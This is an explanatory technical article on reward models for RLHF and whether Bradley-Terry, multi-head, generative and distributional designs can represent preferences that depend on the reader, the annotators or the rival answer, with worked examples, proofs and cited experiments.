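# Bradley-Terry, multi-head and generative reward models: which can represent preferences that depend on context

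## What is a reward model, and in what ways can a preference depend on context?

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers to a prompt. Developers use it in place of human judgement during training, because people cannot read and grade every answer the language model writes. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The language model being trained is called the "policy".

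Reward models matter most where no program can check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all count. Software that can verify a sum or run a piece of code cannot verify such a story. It also cannot verify an explanation for a lay reader, and which explanation is better often depends on who will read it. Reward model designs differ in how much of that dependence they can represent.

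### From answer pairs to a trained policy

The training data is a set of comparisons, in each of which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's example, in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book, is a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the answer about scattering, and the pair goes into the training set with that answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Annotators can also rate each answer separately, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the ratings as extra information.

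*HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset from Nvidia, is a large-scale example of this. Two different language models, from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. Three to five people then independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could also reject both answers as invalid. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and the released set has 40,476 pairs.

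Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data by keeping, for each pair, the three judgements that agreed most closely. If even those three lay more than two steps apart, they dropped the pair because they considered the task too subjective or thought annotators had missed something. Suppose five people judge two explanations, three of them picturing a child as the reader and two picturing a medical student. The filter would keep the three judgements made with a child in mind and discard the other two as outliers. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the evidence that the preference depended on the reader.

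To fit a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next word, with a "head" that returns a single number. They run the model on the prompt with each of two answers, one chosen and one rejected, and adjust the weights so that the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert notes that developers typically go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. The reward model's only input is text, so facts about the annotator or the intended reader affect the score only if someone includes them in that text.

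Developers can then use the finished reward model to train the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rejection sampling is a simpler method, in which developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and fine-tune the policy on those that score best. Best-of-N sampling skips the fine-tuning and returns the top-scoring answer to the user. With any of these methods, a reward model that always scores plain explanations higher will push towards plain explanations for everyone.

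Some developers now use several reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes training separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each expert learns under reward models tailored to its domain's criteria for success, and a final stage distils the experts into one model. This lets the preference depend on context only coarsely, because the criteria vary between domains but this method does not by itself account for differences between readers.

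### Three families of reward model

A **classifier reward model** is a language model with a head that gives one number per answer. Many papers call it "discriminative".

A **multi-head reward model** scores each answer on several named objectives, such as helpfulness or safety, and then combines the scores. In ArmoRM, the usual example, a small network called a gating network sets the weight of each objective based on the prompt. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the result is still a single number.

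A **generative reward model** gives its judgement as text, often after written reasoning. A typical prompt tells a language model to act as an impartial judge, explain its assessment of two answers, and end with a letter that marks the winner or a tie. Some versions instead take the verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classes these as generative reward models too.

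Surveys classify reward models differently. *RRC* (2026) recognises two mainstream types, discriminative and generative, while *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds "implicit" reward models, which derive a reward from weaker signals. Separately, reward models can handle one answer at a time or two together, and a generative judge can do either. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes pairwise preference models, which take both answers in one input and predict the winner without scoring either alone.

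### Three meanings of "context-dependent"

Consider two correct answers to the prompt "How do vaccines work?" The plain answer, P, says that a vaccine gives the body a harmless practice run, so that it can recognise a germ and fight it off later. The technical answer, T, describes antigen presentation, lymphocyte activation and the formation of memory cells. Neither answer is better in general, because a parent reading aloud to a child wants P and a medical student wants T.

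Writers on reward models call preferences "context-dependent" in at least three situations, and the difference between them decides which reward models can cope.

A **stated context** is one where the deciding fact is in the model's input. The prompt might include the line "The reader is a medical student", or the same information might be in a system prompt, a user profile or a written criterion. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, where the preferred response to a technical question may depend on the user's education level. They borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that many preference queries, perhaps most, ask for non-basic judgements. The parent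 and the student form a preference reversal, a pair of contexts under which the preferred answer to the same prompt switches.

**Hidden context** is information that affected the annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Suppose the annotators knew who the reader was, but the dataset recorded only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. If one annotator chose answer P for a parent and another chose answer T for a student, the training set contains the same pair twice with opposite labels, and the model can't tell the two entries apart from the input. If four in five annotators had a parent in mind and the rest had a student in mind, P wins 80% of the time. The data would look the same if all the annotators had the same type of reader in mind and each chose P with 80% probability.

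Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects the annotations but is missing from the reward model's input, and they think it is almost always present. They give the example of an imaginary college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most customers would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which seriously harms the students who need it. Hidden context can come from annotators' identities or from merging datasets that used different criteria, as when developers pool helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and lose track of which is which.

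Annotators often agree on only about 65% of two-way choices, a figure that Pitis and colleagues take from earlier studies and link to unspecified context. Agreement looks much higher in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), but Wang and colleagues credit that partly to removing outliers and pairs with large disagreement. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often readers' needs differ.

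The parent and the student have the same preferences in the stated and the hidden case. The cases differ only in whether the record includes who the reader is, so a developer can turn hidden context into stated context by adding that information to the input.

The context can also be the rival answer, which makes the preference **comparison-dependent**. Suppose the reader is always the same curious adult with no medical training, fully described in the input, who prefers the more detailed of two answers unless it is much harder to follow. A third answer, M, is halfway between P and T in both detail and difficulty. The reader prefers M to P because M is more detailed and only a little harder, and prefers T to M for the same reason. But the reader prefers P to T, because T is much harder to follow than P.

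Whether this reader chooses P depends on the alternative, since they choose M over P but P over T. The ranking M, P, T explains both choices, but it puts T last, and the reader chooses T over M. The three choices therefore form a cycle, which no ranking can reproduce, even with more information about the reader.

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, reviewed evidence that the relative appeal of two options to people often depends on whether a third is on offer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for the same effect in language-model judges, in which the judge sees answers A, B and C, then A, B and D, and the test counts the cases in which the order of A and B flips. Most preference data for reward models compare only two answers at a time, so the only thing that can vary for a given answer is the one it is compared with.

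The best large-scale evidence on pairs comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes and found that one score per model does not fit them, because voters favour the stronger of two closely related models more often than the scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

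This is weaker than a cycle, because the strength of the preference departs from the scores but its direction may still match them. Models built to capture cycles gained almost nothing on held-out Arena votes. The votes compare whole language models across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores answers to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues offer the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis. Hidden context may be part of the cause, since differences among voters could produce the same pattern, and the Arena data cannot separate the two explanations.

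### Representing, learning and steering

Suppose a reward model ranks P above T for both the parent and the medical student. This result alone doesn't show that this type of model "cannot handle context". Whether a model can handle context involves three separate questions, which have different answers and call for different fixes.

One question is whether the model can *represent* the preference, meaning that some setting of its weights produces the right order in every case. This depends on the model's mathematical form and what its input contains, not on the amount of training data. A classifier whose input names the reader can score P higher for the parent and T higher for the student, since these are different inputs. If the input doesn't name the reader, the model has to order the two answers the same way for both readers. A model that gives P, M and T one fixed score each can't reproduce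 the cycle.

A reward model that can represent a context-dependent preference may still not learn it from the training data. If the same answer wins whichever context accompanies the prompt, a model can ignore the context without increasing its training loss. Pitis and colleagues found that existing preference models benefited from added context but did not take full account of it. The one earlier dataset of preferences with context had a related weakness, because those preferences correlated highly with preferences without the context. So they used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which each context is paired with another that reverses the preference. Fine-tuning a reward model on these examples greatly improved its use of context. The model still scored each answer separately, which suggests that the earlier problem came from the training data and that this form of model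 was adequate.

A reward model may also be *steerable* after training, meaning that people can change what it prefers through its input or its exposed weights without retraining it. A user might add "for a medical student" to the prompt, edit the criteria given to a generative judge, or raise the weight on one objective in a multi-head model. A classifier trained on unlabelled votes may have learned the average preference very well and still respond badly to the added phrase, because its training included no such phrases. A generative judge accepts any instruction as input, but testing is needed to show whether its verdict changes in the right way.

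Researchers usually test reward models on preference benchmarks, which measure accuracy as the share of pairs kept out of training that the model orders correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The top models passed 95% on RewardBench, long the most popular benchmark, and Wang and colleagues no longer consider it useful for telling strong models apart. On the harder RM-Bench, their own best model reached 82.4%, against 70.1% for the previous best. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model is itself only a means to a good policy.

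When testing whether a model uses context, the design of the pairs matters more than the overall accuracy. If each pair in a benchmark has one fixed winner, a model can score highly without using any information about the reader. On paired reversals, where the correct order of P and T switches with the context, a model that ignores the context orders them the same way both times and gets exactly half right. Accuracy also measures only which response a model prefers, so a model could score perfectly on the Arena pairs and still get the odds between close relatives wrong.

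## Which preferences can a Bradley-Terry model represent?

A Bradley-Terry reward model can rank the answers to a prompt in any order, and that order can change with context stated in the input. It can't represent a cycle, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. It also can't match every set of pairwise probabilities that fits an order, because it gives each answer one score, and those scores determine the probabilities for all the pairs.

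### Formula, loss and network

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players use the same formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train game-playing and simulated robot agents from people's choices between short video clips. Later work on language models used the same formula with answers instead of clips.

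For a prompt x and two answers A and B, the model gives each answer a score, r(x, A) and r(x, B), and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has no meaning by itself. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to set a threshold above which an answer counts as good.

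For each pair in the training data, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs.

The language model processes the prompt x and one answer y, computing a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. The head takes the dot product of the last token's hidden state, h(x, y), and a single learned weight vector, w, to get the score r(x, y) = w · h(x, y). A separate run scores the other answer. The limits of the Bradley-Terry model all come from scoring each answer without access to the other.

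Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from one set of assumptions about annotators. Each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. A Gaussian distribution gives a similar model, Thurstone's. The most important assumption here is that the biases have the same spread for every pair, however easy or hard the two answers are to compare.

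### The triangle condition

The log-odds score of A against B, written L(A, B), is the logarithm of the probability that annotators prefer A divided by the probability that they prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula it equals the difference between the two answers' scores:

L(A, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Now add the log-odds around a triangle of three answers. Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels:

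L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0.

Conversely, if every triangle sums to zero, a Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences. We can set C's score to 0 and let every other answer's score be its log-odds against C. Because the triangles sum to zero, the differences between these scores equal the remaining log-odds. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves more generally that, when annotators have compared only some of the pairs, suitable scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

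The triangle condition is much stronger than transitivity, which only requires that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. It constrains the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but their ten scores have only nine independent differences, so nine numbers must determine all 45 probabilities.

### A cycle in which each preference holds 80% of the time

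The adult reader in the earlier example prefers M to P, P to T and T to M, where P is the plain explanation of vaccines, T the technical one and M the one in between. If each preference holds 80% of the time, each log-odds is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The three add up to about 4.16, but a Bradley-Terry model requires them to add up to 0, so no scores can reproduce these preferences.

Training still produces scores, and if the reader compares each pair once, those scores are equal. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) show in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that at the best fit, each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. M can expect 0.8 wins against P and 0.2 against T, for a total of 1, and P and T have the same total. Equal scores predict half a win in each of a player's two comparisons, which also totals 1. Hamilton and colleagues also prove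 that the best fit is unique as long as the comparisons connect all the players, so equal scores are the only solution.

The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would for three equally good answers. More data of the same kind would not change this. Breaking the tie helps only partly, because any strict ranking gets at most two of the three pairs right. The ranking T, M, P would match 60% of the reader's individual choices, whereas a model that could represent the cycle would match 80%.

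The result also depends on which pairs the reader sees. Suppose the data contain no comparisons between P and T. The two remaining pairs no longer form a loop, so the model fits them exactly, with T 1.39 above M and M 1.39 above P. It predicts that the reader prefers T to P 94% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. If the missing pair is M and P instead, the fitted ranking is P, T, M, and the plain answer moves from last place to first with no change in the reader's preferences. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the triangle condition fails, at least two ways of choosing the pairs lead to different scores.

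### Transitive preferences that still don't fit

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 2.197, so by the triangle condition, the log-odds of A over C must be 4.394, a probability of 98.8%.

The true figure could easily be 90%. If annotators always recognise the better answer but give a random label 20% of the time, through haste or misclicks, half of the random labels are still right by luck. The better answer then wins 90% of comparisons, however large the difference in quality. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random response, because people's error rate doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better. This limits any predicted preference to 95%. They didn't explain why they chose 10%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a variant that estimates the share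 of random responses from the data. The standard loss for language-model reward models has no term for random responses.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the standard model predicts about 84% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 96% for A over C, when the true probability is 90% for each. All three predictions are wrong, but they still rank A, B and C correctly, which would be good enough for many purposes.

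A Bradley-Terry model also gets the ranking wrong in some other transitive cases. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies three-player games in which the best player narrowly beats both of the others, while the second-best player beats the third by a wide margin. Xing gives a similar example for reward models. Annotators prefer A to B about 60% of the time, A to C about 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, so every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C. But A's expected wins total 1.20, while B's total 1.28 because of its large margin over C. A fitted Bradley-Terry model has to reproduce these totals, so it ranks B above A and predicts that annotators will prefer B to A 53% of the time.

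A Bradley-Terry model could represent the ranking A, B, C with any scores in that order. Training leads to a different ranking because the loss depends on how accurate the predicted probabilities are, and no scores get all three probabilities right. Bertrand and colleagues correct the ranking by giving each player a second number, which they call consistency, that increases or reduces the effect of a difference in strength.

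Xing offers a reason to expect such patterns in human feedback. People can split almost evenly because two answers are close in quality, or because the answers differ greatly in a way that takes effort to notice, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in score. In Xing's example, the size of the majority reflects both how much attention each comparison received and how much better one answer was, and Xing proves that the two effects can't be separated using the choices alone.

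### What training recovers when the assumption fails

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. So training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the preferences that annotators expressed, where "closest" depends on both the preferences and the choice of pairs.

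They tested this on synthetic data. They took preferences that fit the formula and altered them so that they no longer fit, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached the same target in both versions. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8 with the original preferences, and from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered ones. Much of the remaining error in the altered version would persist with any amount of data.

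The Bradley-Terry model that best fits a set of preferences can reverse the overall preference between two groups of answers, as well as the preference within a single pair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups. Answers in one group tend to win comparisons against the other, but their fitted scores are lower on average.

Knowing how the answer pairs in a dataset were made can help a developer judge whether the assumption is reasonable. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are produced independently, for example by two generators that share no information, one writing good answers and the other bad ones. The answers are not independent if someone made the chosen one by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat such editing as a warning sign rather than proof of a bad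 fit, since preferences can satisfy the triangle condition even when the answers in each pair are related.

The triangle condition usually can't be checked directly with reward-model data. Sun and colleagues note that a dataset with N answers typically has only N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears in one pair. Two answers to a prompt can't form a triangle, and suitable scores exist for any single pair. A conflict could still arise across prompts, because the same network scores all of them. For example, annotators might prefer extra detail in close comparisons but penalize it in lopsided ones. No single prompt would show a cycle, but a network that learns a general value for detail couldn't fit both patterns.

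Chatbot Arena, where people compare the same language models thousands of times, does contain closed loops. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models and split the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a remainder that they can't. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that these votes violate the triangle condition, but the violation is small. After a correction for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, whereas for the 80% cycle it loses 0.28 bits, roughly 200 times as much.

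Preferences without a cycle can also leave such a remainder, as the transitive example with 90% for every pair would. Xing warns that pooling many prompts and annotators could produce it too. The remainder is small, which is consistent with Bakshi and colleagues' finding that models built for cycles barely improved predictions of Arena votes.

### When only the order has to be right

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers as the true reward does, whether or not its predicted probabilities are accurate. They call this "order consistency", a weaker goal than that of the Bradley-Terry model. For example, a developer who generates 500 answers and keeps the best one uses only their order, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward, such as doubling or cubing it, selects the same answer.

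That goal permits simpler training methods. The one they test splits each pair of answers into two separate examples, one labelled a winner and the other a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to tell winners from losers, and its log-odds that a new answer is a winner serve as the score.

Experiments compared the Bradley-Terry loss with the classification loss in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. An existing reward model replaced the human annotators, with controlled amounts of noise that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Each trained reward model then selected answers, which were scored by the existing reward model to measure the improvement. The classification loss generally did better, and its results fell less as noise increased, but the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were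 wrong.

The noise in these simulations followed the logistic formula, so they satisfied the Bradley-Terry assumption by design. The classification loss still did better in most comparisons, which suggests that its advantage lies in learning from noisy data. The classifier can't represent a wider range of preferences, because it also gives each answer one score and so can't represent a cycle. In the transitive example where A has narrow majorities, it would also wrongly rank B first if the numbers of comparisons were equal, because its score would then reflect each answer's overall win rate, which is 60% for A and 64% for B.

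The sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, as well as their order, when developers train a policy by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) restates the standard result that the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a lead of 2.20 (the log-odds for 90%) makes an answer 9 times as likely relative to its rival as it was before training, and a lead of 4.39 (the log-odds for 98.8%) makes it 81 times as likely. A reward model that overstates the gap between A and C in this way ranks the two answers correctly but still pushes the policy much harder towards A.

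### Stated context

None of these limits prevents the preferred answer from changing with the reader. Let z stand for a stated context, such as "The reader is a medical student". With z in the input, the score becomes r(x, z, y) and the formula is

P(A preferred to B, given z) = σ(r(x, z, A) − r(x, z, B)).

Suppose parents prefer P to T 80% of the time and medical students prefer T to P 80% of the time. To match these rates, the model must score P 1.39 higher than T when z names a parent, and T 1.39 higher than P when z names a student. It can do both because the formula doesn't tie the scores for one reader to the scores for the other. Pukdee and colleagues likewise state their condition for a good fit separately for each context. With enough network capacity, a Bradley-Terry model can give every context its own ranking of the answers.

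A reward model with a single weight vector w can still represent preferences that depend on context. Although w is the same for every input, the hidden state it multiplies depends on the prompt, the context and the answer together. The network must learn an interaction between context and answer. If the score were just the sum of a context part and an answer part, the context part would be the same for P and T and would cancel in the subtraction. For example, a network that had learned only to lower both scores for students, because they ask harder questions, would still prefer the same answer for everyone. Pitis and colleagues' fine-tuned model shows that a network of this type can learn the interaction from suitable data.

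Standard datasets compare answers only under the same prompt and context, so the scores for different contexts are on unrelated scales. Sun and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts, which improved their reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were similar. Such comparisons put all the scores on a common scale, but they also create new loops, so the triangle condition must hold across prompts and contexts as well as within them.

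Adding context doesn't let the model represent the cycle among P, M and T, because the description of the reader is the same in all three comparisons. A developer could also add the rival answer to the input, but the model would then score a pair of answers instead of a single answer, which would make it a pairwise preference model.

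## What happens when the deciding context is missing from the data?

When a dataset doesn't record who the reader was, training fits one score per answer to all readers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple case in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. The two answers get nearly equal scores, and neither user is satisfied. If the context was recorded, developers can avoid this by including it in the input.

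### How one score averages over annotators

Suppose 60% of annotators favour answer A by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% favour answer B by 10. Utility here means how much an answer is worth to a person, on the same scale as Bradley-Terry scores. A person with a gap of 10 between two answers picks the worse one only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The pooled preference for A is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−10) ≈ 0.528.

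A wins 52.8% of the comparisons, so training sets A's score about 0.11 above B's (log(0.528 / 0.472)). But A's average utility is 2.8 lower than B's, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8.

The two measures disagree because each annotator has one vote per comparison, however much they care about it. The minority already choose B almost every time, so if their gap were 1,000 instead of 10, A would still win 52.8% of the time.

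Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two answers, the fitted order follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average win rate against the answers in the pool. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score. The result holds because training matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins, and an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent. Answers with more wins must therefore have higher scores.

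An answer's win rate depends on which answers it is compared with, so the pool of answers can determine the ranking. Suppose 60% of annotators have a parent in mind and 40% a medical student, and everyone chooses without error. If the pool holds only the plain answer P and the technical answer T, P scores higher. If the pool also includes T2, a slightly worse version of T, the first group ranks the answers P, T, T2 and the second ranks them T, T2, P. P beats each rival 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2 expected wins. T beats P 40% of the time and T2 every time, for a total of 1.4. Adding T2 changes nobody's preference between P and T, but the fitted model now scores T above P.

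Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the annotators who have a parent in mind pretended to prefer T2 to T, T's total would fall to 0.8 and T2's would rise to 1.0, so P would rank first again.

### When the Borda count and average utility agree

The fitted order matches the order of average utilities if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for most ordinary kinds of noise, including uniform and normal. Without that condition, the fitted order can differ from the order of average utilities even when the majority in every pair favours the answer with the higher average utility. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

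Their synthetic experiment shows how much the fitted scores can differ from average utility. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. Average utility therefore equals the number across the whole range, but the win rate falls from about 90% just below 0.8 to about 45% at 0.8, and the fitted scores closely follow the win rate.

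Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. It replaces each answer's utility in a hidden context with the share of answers ranked below it, then averages these shares over contexts. An answer that is vital to someone and one that is merely their favourite are both near the top percentile, which is why the imaginary college-admissions chatbot undervalues information about the Pell Grant. But average utility isn't always a safer target. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

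### Consistent annotators can produce a cycle

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. For example, in three equal groups of annotators, the first might rank three answers A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each preference in the cycle has a two-thirds majority.

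A fitted Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers equal scores, as it did for the earlier 80% cycle. The same problem arises when each group follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. For example, if every group scores its first, second and third choices 4, 2 and 0, their pooled preferences form a cycle with 59% majorities.

This cycle disappears once the input includes each annotator's group, unlike the curious adult's cycle among P, M and T, because every group has a consistent ranking. A developer could find out which kind of cycle a dataset contains by asking the same people to compare all three pairs, several times if their choices are noisy.

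### Giving each answer a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces each answer's score with a probability distribution over scores. It needs no new data. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and sets

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. In both versions, a wide distribution marks an answer whose value seems to depend on something outside the input.

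They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Pooling the halves makes the criterion used for each comparison a hidden context. They gave each reward model pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and counted how often the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

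| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

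The cautious versions score an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers that do badly under either criterion. All of the improvement came from this scoring rule, since without it the distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did.

The method also estimates how much hidden context a dataset contains, using the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop on the combined data is good evidence that the method detected the missing criterion. A low figure for a single dataset would be harder to interpret, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count annotators' random errors as hidden context.

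A distribution for each answer doesn't show how opinions of different answers are related. For the vaccine explanations, the model could learn that P and T both have widely spread values, but not that the people who value P highly value T little. It therefore can't predict which answer a particular reader wants. The model might still be useful to a cautious developer, since the in-between answer M could have the best worst case.

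Distributional models can represent only some cycles. In the mean-and-variance version, the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so no cycle is possible. The categorical version compares independent draws, which allows weak cycles. Suppose A's score is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But if a developer reduces each distribution to its mean or a percentile to train the policy, the resulting scores put the answers in a single order.

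### What anonymous choices can't reveal

An 80% win rate for P over T could reflect a mix of intended readers or random variation in everyone's choices. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add that some annotators may have had no preference and picked an answer because the interface required one. They prove that anonymous two-way choices on a pair reveal its overall win rate but not how much each cause contributed. Depending on the cause, a developer might average out random errors, personalise the model if annotators have lasting differences, or ask a clarifying question if many people have no clear preference.

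Asking the same annotator twice helps distinguish the two explanations of the 80% figure. Two different annotators disagree about P and T 32% of the time under either explanation. If annotators differ only in which reader they have in mind and always keep to it, one annotator's two judgements never disagree. If everyone chooses at random with 80% probability, one annotator's two judgements disagree 32% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the disagreement rate between different annotators minus the rate for the same annotator asked twice measures lasting disagreement exactly. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference.

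The proof by Saravanan and colleagues assumes that an annotator's two judgements are independent once the annotator's type is fixed. Real annotators may remember and repeat their first choice, which would make random errors look like firm preferences. They may also picture a different reader the second time, and the method would treat any resulting change in their choice as noise. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data.

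Even choices across many different pairs can fail to reveal the mix of annotator types if each annotator makes only one choice. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) study this problem in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that vary between people. If half the annotators have exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody had any preference. Developers could not tell these two cases apart even with infinitely many annotators.

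Choices among three answers can separate these cases. Suppose half the annotators give P, M and T scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give −2, 0 and 2. Two-way comparisons all split evenly, but when annotators pick their favourite of the three, P and T each get 44% of the choices and M gets 12%. People with no preferences would pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires, among other things, that the answers' features vary enough and that people's weights are unrelated to which answers they see.

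Three-way choices brought only a modest gain in simulation. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training one language model per type. Switching from two-way to three-way choices raised accuracy on the opposed types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, while accuracy on the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the users' true types gave accuracies between 71% and 77%.

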